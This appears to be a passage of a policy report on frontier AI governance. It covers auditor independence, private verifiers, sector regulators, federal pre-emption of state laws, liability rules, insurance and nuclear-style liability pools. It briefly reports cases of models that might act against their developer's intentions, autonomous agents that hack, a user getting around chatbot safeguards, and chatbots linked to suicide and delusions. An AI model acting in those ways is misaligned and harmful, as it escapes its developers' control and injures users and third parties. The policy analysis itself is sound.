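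The factories probably responded because the regulator could act on an honest report, including by closing a plant. An accurate audit of an AI developer would achieve less if the only consequence were a fine equal to a few minutes of sales. The experiment also changed several things at once, so the results can't be attributed to random assignment and central payment alone. The repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus may have been just as important.

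AI verifiers would face more pressure than Gujarat's auditors. Perhaps five companies would have to hire a verifier, so a verifier could easily depend on a single client. The Under Secretary could instead assign verifiers from the licensed pool and pay them through a levy on developers. With so few verifiers, assignment would not be very random, but a developer could no longer dismiss a verifier for a critical report.

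Repeat checks are harder to do for AI safety plans than for pollution. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two competent experts may disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate. They could still rerun the same tests on the same model and compare the results. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, although the developer might pay for that one too. American financial auditing has a stronger version of this check. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a public board has reinspected a sample of company audits, and in its 2023 inspections it found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46 per cent of those it reviewed. The board picks riskier audits, so the figure overstates the general failure rate, but the gaps might have gone unnoticed without these inspections.

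### Private bodies as regulators

The idea of competing private verifiers owes much to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom. The paper proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Developers would join voluntarily, in return for protection from some lawsuits over what their users do.

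Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, because developers update their models almost weekly. For example, legal thresholds written before reasoning models appeared missed some systems that were plainly at the frontier. He would therefore regulate the company as a whole, including its internal research, rather than one model at a time. Private bodies could try different methods, pay technical staff more than the federal pay scale allows, and pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

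The FRONTIER Act keeps the competing verifiers from Ball's plan and much of its focus on companies, but makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives them no protection from lawsuits. Compulsory verification addresses the weakest part of Ball's plan, which is that a careless developer could stay out of a voluntary scheme. However, competition would still tend to reward the cheapest and least demanding verifier.

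Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the FRONTIER Act relies on the threat of losing a licence. Fathom hopes that verifiers will be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but catastrophes are too rare to show quickly which verifiers are good. If a lax verifier's approval left a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the verifier would still have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years. Victims could rarely sue it either, because the bill shields licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Regulators would have to judge verifiers by smaller incidents and by repeating their work.

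### Compliance so far

The record before these laws was mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023 and 2024. Companies averaged just over half of the available points overall but only 17 per cent for protecting model parameters from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed.

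Companies have also reported late often enough to matter. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, though it had promised reports for major new models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a delay of that length could bring a fine of $21 million, which is less than half an hour of revenue for Google's parent company.

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's published plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. The group said the plan required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied any violation and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long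 periods, but it conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 gave the group a written commitment to cite, but it did not provide an outside auditor to determine what the commitment meant or whether OpenAI had kept it.

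## Sector regulators, national agencies and state governments

Deciding who enforces a rule is separate from deciding what the rule requires. A medical regulator, a national AI agency and the state of California could each demand the same incident report from a developer, but they would differ in how well they understood it, which companies they had jurisdiction over and which activities they could stop.

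### One model under three regulators

Suppose a developer retrains a general model and the new version sometimes misplaces decimal points. A hospital uses the model to suggest drug doses, a bank uses it to read loan applications, and a carmaker uses it in a driver-assistance system. In the United States, a different regulator oversees each use.

| Regulator | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
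| Food and Drug Administration | Evidence about products sold to diagnose or treat patients, and reports of injuries | Sale of the dosing product |
| Bank supervisors | The bank's records and tests, and some services that suppliers perform for it | The bank's use of the model |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Crash reports and evidence of defects | A defective system, by ordering the carmaker to repair it |

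Sector regulators can have a large effect within their own fields. In December 2023, after a federal safety investigation, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to change the software that checks whether drivers using Autopilot are paying attention. In the decimal-point example, though, each regulator would see a few odd cases, and only the developer could connect them. The FDA's authority also depends on what the seller says a product is for. A doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot the same dosing question is probably using something the FDA has never reviewed.

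None of the three regulators has general authority over how the developer trains the model, how its staff use the model before release, or how well it guards the parameters against theft. Sector law can cover some suppliers, however. Since 2025, Britain's Treasury has been able to designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, and financial regulators can then set standards for them. Those standards cover only the services a supplier sells to financial firms, so a developer could meet them and still train its next model carelessly.

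### Regulating the use, the model or the company

A use-based rule applies when someone uses AI for a listed purpose, such as lending, whichever model they choose. A model-based rule applies when a model has a certain property, usually training computation above a threshold. An entity-based rule applies to a company because of a feature such as how much it spends on AI.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should mainly target companies. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The threshold would exempt start-ups, and they expect the list of companies above it to change more slowly than the technology.

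They think compute thresholds are a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at programming because it spent more time reasoning before it answered. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can also run dozens of small models together as one system. Counting the operations is difficult too, because a law would have to decide whether to include a training run that failed and restarted, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. Companies could exploit these rules to stay below the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid the counting but give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

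Some dangers come from how a developer operates or from several models used together, rather than from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. One model may be good at acting independently while another can explain how to make a pathogen, and the two may be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It makes more sense to regulate drugs one at a time, because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous.

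Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that did not pass in that form. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans or other services. They point out that this might have covered an employer who posted a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees it. Use-based rules also place duties on people who are unlikely to detect when a model is deceiving them.

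A better-drafted law could avoid the job-advertisement problem, and there are good reasons to regulate uses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Whether the output does harm depends on circumstances that only the user or someone overseeing the user can see.

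The acceptable rate of error also varies. If a model makes one mistake in every thousand prescriptions it checks, it will make 200 mistakes a year at a hospital that checks 200,000. If the hospital's pharmacists would have made 400, using the model may save lives, but if they would have made 50, the hospital should not rely on it. A medical regulator can find out how many mistakes pharmacists make. A rule for hospitals also applies whether the model comes from OpenAI or a start-up, or was downloaded for free.

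Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their entity-based approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to smaller companies, and they admit to having no very good answer. The results for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, suggest that hacking abilities have begun to spread in this way. An American law aimed at companies that spend heavily on AI would not bind a foreign developer with no business in the United States, or a criminal who ran its model at home. A use-based rule would do no more to stop the criminal than existing laws against hacking already do.

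The FRONTIER Act combines two of the approaches. A compute threshold determines which developers it covers, and their revenue and AI spending determine how much they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible step towards a fully entity-based law. The Act still does not cover a rich company whose models all stay below the threshold.

### How four governments divide the work

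Britain relies mostly on its sector regulators. In 2023 the government set out five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them under their own laws. The AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model for testing or to block its release. This arrangement uses existing expertise, but some AI products fall into gaps between the regulators' powers. In early 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated the social network X over sexual images that people had made with the chatbot Grok, and explained that the law it was enforcing did not cover every chatbot.

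In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, a government update on AI had listed no bill on frontier models. A single regulator could close the gaps, but if it took over every use of AI it would need its own experts on medicine, finance and transport. A smaller body that oversaw only developers and shared what it learned with the sector regulators would cost less and cover most of what those regulators now miss.

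The European Union has roughly that arrangement. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with them. A national authority investigating a hiring tool can ask the AI Office for help if it can't get information about the underlying model. This means the 27 member states don't each need a team that can test frontier models. But a national authority that traces a fault to the model has to pass the problem to Brussels. The EU has also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, so there is little evidence yet of how well the two levels work together.

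China writes separate rules for different kinds of service. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, rules for synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, and rules for labelling AI-made content in 2025. One chatbot may have to comply with several sets of rules, but the national internet regulator leads on all of them, so companies still deal mainly with one authority. The regulator can also move fast. For example, the generative AI rules took effect about four months after the first draft.

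The United States has no general AI regulator. Sector agencies apply older laws, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers submit voluntarily. States have filled part of the gap. Most of their AI laws concern the most harmful uses, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), but California and New York also regulate frontier developers directly. Because states and the federal government can both claim authority over the same company, the main American dispute is about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law.

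### Pre-emption by order and by statute

Congress can override state law by passing a statute. An executive order cannot do that by itself, but it can put pressure on states. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as overridden where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Courts let agencies override state law through binding regulations when Congress has authorised them, but a policy statement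 is not binding.

Federal pressure has coincided with weaker state laws, even without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a narrower law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, since National Law Review notes that the governor expressed doubts about the original act the day he signed it. The evidence that pressure mattered is clearer in Utah, where Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

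Attempts to override state AI laws by federal statute have gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan's narrower June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan presented this as a modest trade in which California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would become national standards and state attorneys general would help enforce them. The laws that would simply disappear were California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarking AI-made images, audio and video.

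In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts would have overridden much more. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, a matter federal law reserved for national regulation. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots might fall if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have cancelled parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have cancelled several states' rules on chatbots for children. He was more worried about laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks grow.

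When the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they dropped the general ban on laws about development. Their bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone state laws that protect children or govern the people who use AI. Trahan's November summary goes further, making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

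A federal floor is easy to apply when two rules differ only in degree. A state law requiring incident reports within 24 hours would plainly be stricter than a federal law allowing 72. It is harder to compare a state law that requires companies to publish an audit with a federal law that requires a more thorough audit but keeps it secret. The courts would probably have to decide which protects people better.

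### One national rule or state experiment

Expertise is the strongest argument for a national rule. Bullock argues that federal agencies have far more capacity than states to run complicated technical programmes. For example, Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but does not explicitly authorise any agency to write them. The Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department write such standards. It would also have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale. Bullock supported these parts of the draft but thought the harm from its pre-emption of state law outweighed the benefits of the rest.

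Companies stress the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

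The cost argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar. A developer that meets the strictest deadline also meets the others, so it can usually follow one set of procedures everywhere. Rules about how AI is used are more likely to conflict. Keith reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of state laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it.

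Supporters of state laws answer that states act when Congress does not. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", and the Great American AI Act, for example, copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. State enforcement also provides a backup if federal officials neglect the law or favour a particular company.

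Frontier models are a poor subject for this kind of experiment, though. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so comparing the safety of Californians and Nevadans cannot show whether California's law worked. California's rules also affect customers elsewhere who cannot vote for its legislature. Rules about use are easier to compare, because one state can restrict AI in hiring while its neighbour does not. Fiefia himself would divide the work along these lines, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state borders and states keeping authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

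### After the November elections

The Democratic victories of November 2026 made a broad override of state law less likely, at least for the next two years, because several of the party's leaders on AI want federal minimum standards that states can exceed. Representative Ted Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair in November, opposes any bill that would bar states from exceeding federal standards and is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may advance her new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

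Passing a law will still take Republican votes. Democrats will be four short of the 60 Senate votes they normally need to end debate on a bill. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. A bill setting minimum federal standards that states could exceed would also offer the technology industry much less than the pre-emption it has asked for, so companies may not press Republicans to support it.

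Democrats have not settled which agency should be in charge. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's shutdown bill give emergency powers to different departments, and that a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new safety agency. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In early December, AP found no agreement on pre-emption or on a new Senate committee.

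People close to the debate disagree about how likely a law is. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. At a panel in Washington that week, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

The states may move first. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill from his new seat in the state Senate. More state laws would strengthen the industry's case for a single national rule, and might also make the industry willing to accept stricter federal duties in exchange for one.

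## Liability and insurance

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. The prospect of a lawsuit can also lead a developer to take more precautions, because it avoids paying damages for any accident it prevents.

### How damages change a developer's care

The standard economic model treats safety as something a company buys. A developer spends *x* on precautions, which lowers *p(x)*, the chance of harm. If the harm happens, its size is *H*. The total cost to society is:

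*x + p(x)H*

The best level of precaution minimizes the sum of the cost of precaution and the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes bears both costs, so it chooses the same level out of self-interest.

A judgment-proof company, whose payable assets *A* are smaller than *H*, minimises *x + p(x)A* instead and takes too little care.

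Suppose $0.5 billion of extra testing would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, a saving of twice the cost of the tests. But a developer with $20 billion of assets available to pay damages would reduce its own expected damages only from $0.4 billion to $0.2 billion, so it would skip the tests. It would need $50 billion of such assets before the tests saved it as much as they cost.

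A company's incentive to test depends as much on its chance of losing in court as on its assets. If a company could pay the full $100 billion but expected to escape half of its liability, testing would reduce its expected liability by $0.5 billion, which would only cover the cost of testing.

### Developers worth more than a trillion dollars

OpenAI and Anthropic might not be able to pay for a $100 billion disaster, even though their November valuations were several times that amount. Those valuations reflect the profits investors expect rather than cash, and a disaster would reduce those profits. Secured lenders would also collect before the victims did, and suppliers with broken contracts would compete with them for what remained.

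Deterrence depends more on how much a company's owners can lose than on how much victims can collect. If a judgment bankrupted Anthropic, its shareholders would lose the whole company even if the victims recovered only a fraction of their losses. The owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion therefore have a much stronger reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than the owners of a start-up.

Liability can give shareholders too little reason to prevent very large disasters. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Suppose a precaution lowered the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic of that size by one in a thousand. It would save society an expected $16 billion. Shareholders who would lose $1.5 trillion in such a pandemic would save an expected $1.5 billion, so they would reject the precaution if it cost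 them $5 billion.

A rich company can also limit its liability by putting a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, because a parent does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. A small firm that retrains an open-weight model may have very few assets to lose.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Harm the victim bears |
|---|---|---|
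| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Harm that reasonable care would not have prevented |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm | Only what the developer cannot pay |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Harm from a product that the law considers safe enough |

In negligence cases, American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, as Judge Learned Hand did in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In the example above, skipping the tests is negligent because they cost $0.5 billion and prevent $1 billion of expected harm. If a developer runs them, a 1 per cent risk of disaster remains, but the developer owes nothing if the disaster happens.

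Strict liability would make the developer pay for that remaining risk too, which would give it a reason to try to invent safer methods and to consider whether to release the model at all. This is a large advantage for frontier AI, because experts have not agreed on what adequate care involves and a court could hardly blame a developer for failing to use a method that doesn't exist.

Negligence can work better than strict liability when a company could pay for only part of the harm. A developer with $30 billion of payable assets, for example, faces expected damages of $0.6 billion under either rule if it skips the tests. Under negligence, it runs them, because spending $0.5 billion on the tests removes its liability. It skips them under strict liability, because it would still face $0.3 billion of expected damages after testing, for a total of $0.8 billion. In this example, negligence gives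 any developer with more than $25 billion of payable assets enough reason to run the tests, while strict liability does so only for those with more than $50 billion. But this advantage depends on the court knowing which tests the developer should have run.

Product liability is strict in principle, but in design cases many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings the rule close to negligence. Someone harmed by a language model's answer might therefore need an expert to show that different training would have prevented that answer without making the model much less useful.

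### Proving who caused the harm

Suppose a criminal uses a software firm's coding assistant to break into a hospital's records. The assistant runs on a frontier developer's general model, which the firm connected to other tools, and the hospital used weak passwords. A patient suing the developer would normally have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the break-in and that this kind of misuse was foreseeable. The developer could reply that the criminal would otherwise have used another model, an argument that gets stronger as open-weight models improve.

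AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, pose a different problem because there may be no criminal. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

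Contracts can shift the cost of an AI's mistakes to someone else. One major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a clause may stop a customer from suing the provider, but it does not bind anyone who never agreed to it.

The best-known American injury cases involve chatbot users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

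Causation is central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in August 2025 after his suicide. OpenAI answered that he had violated its terms by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Because Adams was not the user, her case comes closer to the harm to outsiders that supporters of AI regulation worry about most.

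Developers have paid much more over copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The authors could identify the copied books, but the families in the chatbot cases have to show what a person would have done without the chatbot.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has made some of this proof easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems and cloud services, and treats AI providers as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An update that substantially changes an older product could also bring it under the new rules, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* explains. That could matter a great deal for AI models, which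 developers change often.

Victims still have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but they don't have to prove carelessness. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). The company can try to rebut either presumption.

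A manufacturer remains responsible for software updates under its control and for safety updates it should have supplied. Legal 500 adds that the manufacturer's liability is not reduced if a hacker exploited a flaw in the product. This answers part of the developer's defence in the hospital example.

The directive has large gaps as a remedy for catastrophic risk. Only people can claim, so a company cannot recover its own losses. The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and personal data, but not a bank's lost business. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In most countries a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may use this defence often, since dangerous abilities can appear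 unexpectedly. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

National adoption is incomplete. Reed Smith found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws. Germany published its law on 27 October, and its courts will also be able to order third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators, to produce evidence (A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026)). As of 4 December, five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)), and Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*). Because an EU directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, victims in a late country will mostly have to rely on the old rules until it passes its law. Courts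 must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Negligence claims remain under each country's own law.

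### American bills

Americans harmed by AI rely mainly on state law. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken every possible care. Under the bill, a model's design includes its unexpected skills, so a developer could not argue that an unplanned ability to hack was separate from the product it had designed.

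Under the bill, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business that used its model could owe the same damages. A hospital, for example, would then have a reason to choose a developer with money or insurance, which would help victims but put start-ups and foreign open-weight developers at a disadvantage. The bill lists only individuals and attorneys general as those who may sue, so a hacked company might have no claim of its own, even though the bill's headings mention harm to business.

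If the AI LEAD Act became law, anyone suing afterward could rely on it, even for earlier harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* identifies this as a possible due process problem. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no later action.

In October 2026 Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it did not install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Without the words "reason to know", a developer could reduce its liability by not testing whether its agent could hack.

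Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, which the commerce secretary would enforce. But Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

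### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell set out four conditions for choosing between the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

| Condition | Liability is better if | Regulation is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risks and precautions better than officials | Officials understand them at least as well |
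| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for the harm they may cause | The harm could exceed their assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify and prove the cause | Companies would often escape a claim |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts have few cases | Enforcing a rule costs less than repeated lawsuits |

Frontier developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Regulation is better suited to catastrophic risk, because the worst harms would exceed any company's assets and developers might avoid lawsuits if the cause were impossible to prove. Liability costs less to administer, but the savings are small compared with losses on that scale.

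Liability is better suited to ordinary harms. If an AI accounting tool loses a customer $50,000, the customer knows whom to blame and the developer can pay, while officials would find it hard to write a rule for every such mistake. Shavell also favoured combining liability with regulation, so that regulation sets a minimum and liability rewards precautions that officials had not thought of. That combination suits a developer whose products can cause both kinds of harm.

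### Weil's charge for uninsurable risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, tries to extend liability to disasters that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that when a smaller accident reveals that a developer also took an uninsurable risk, courts add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

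In simplified form, let *r* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe of size *U*, and let *n* be the expected number of smaller accidents with the same underlying cause. Each smaller accident would carry punitive damages of:

*rU ÷ n*

If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $1 billion. If five smaller accidents were also expected, the developer would pay $200 million in punitive damages for each one, in addition to compensating the victim. Its expected punitive damages would total $1 billion, so it would have a reason to buy any precaution that removed the risk for less.

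Weil would also apply strict liability to dangerous AI development and require insurance. Under his plan, courts would impose punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness, which American law usually requires. Two Supreme Court rulings are also obstacles. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a victim's loss in the example were $1 million, the punitive award would be 200 times that. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) barred juries from using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case.

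Judges and juries would also have to estimate *r*, and experts' estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A tenfold error in *r* produces a tenfold error in the damages. The plan fails for a catastrophe that no smaller accidents precede, and it gives developers a reason to hide the accidents that would reveal the risk. It would therefore need the incident reporting and whistleblower protection that disclosure laws provide.

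### What insurance can and cannot do

A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. In the opening example, if the risk applied each year, a policy covering the full $100 billion would cost at least $2 billion a year without the extra tests and $1 billion with them. A developer with only $20 billion would now run the tests because they would save it $1 billion in premiums. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's work.

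Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell whether the developer is being careful. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, insurance removes even the weak incentive the developer had before. Premiums also depend on liability law. The think tank LawAI, where Bullock works, argues that premiums for compulsory insurance would stop tracking risk if legal gaps or immunity kept companies from being liable.

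Private insurers could not provide such a policy today. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, or 0.3 per cent of the harm in the example. Natural disasters worldwide cost insurers about $140 billion in 2024, so one AI disaster could cost them most of what they pay out for natural disasters in a bad year. Insurers also fear many claims at once, because thousands of their customers may rely on the same model.

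Some insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. Exclusions may encourage companies to buy separate AI policies, under which insurers inspect them more closely, and specialist insurers have begun to sell such policies. If a company's ordinary policy excludes AI and it has not bought a separate one, people harmed by its AI can collect only from the company's own assets.

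### The nuclear insurance pool

Nuclear power once had a similar problem. Insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a possible reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without more insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. At first, private insurers covered $60 million per accident, the government added $500 million, and the law capped total liability at $560 million.

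Today the operator of each large reactor buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in annual instalments. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. Above that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer.

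The American cap leaves most of the damage from a severe accident uncovered. Japan's government estimated in 2023 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 23.4 trillion yen, or more than $150 billion. Japanese law placed no cap on the operator's liability, but the company could not pay and the state had to provide the money. Removing the American cap would therefore expose owners to larger losses without guaranteeing victims full compensation.

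When nuclear operators share liability payments, each has a reason to worry about the others' safety. In 1979 the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. A similar payment pool for AI might lead developers to exchange information about accidents and press a careless rival to improve.

A pool would also spread the cost of one company's mistakes among its members. Suppose five AI developers agreed to pay $20 billion each after any $100 billion disaster. The developer responsible would pay only a fifth of the damage, so running the $0.5 billion of tests would again reduce its expected payments by just $0.2 billion. Charging developers with poor safety records more would restore some of the incentive to prevent disasters, but a pool with five members and no past catastrophes would have little evidence for setting those charges. A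 federal licensing authority also sets minimum safety standards for nuclear operators, regardless of what their pool charges.

### Certification as a legal defence

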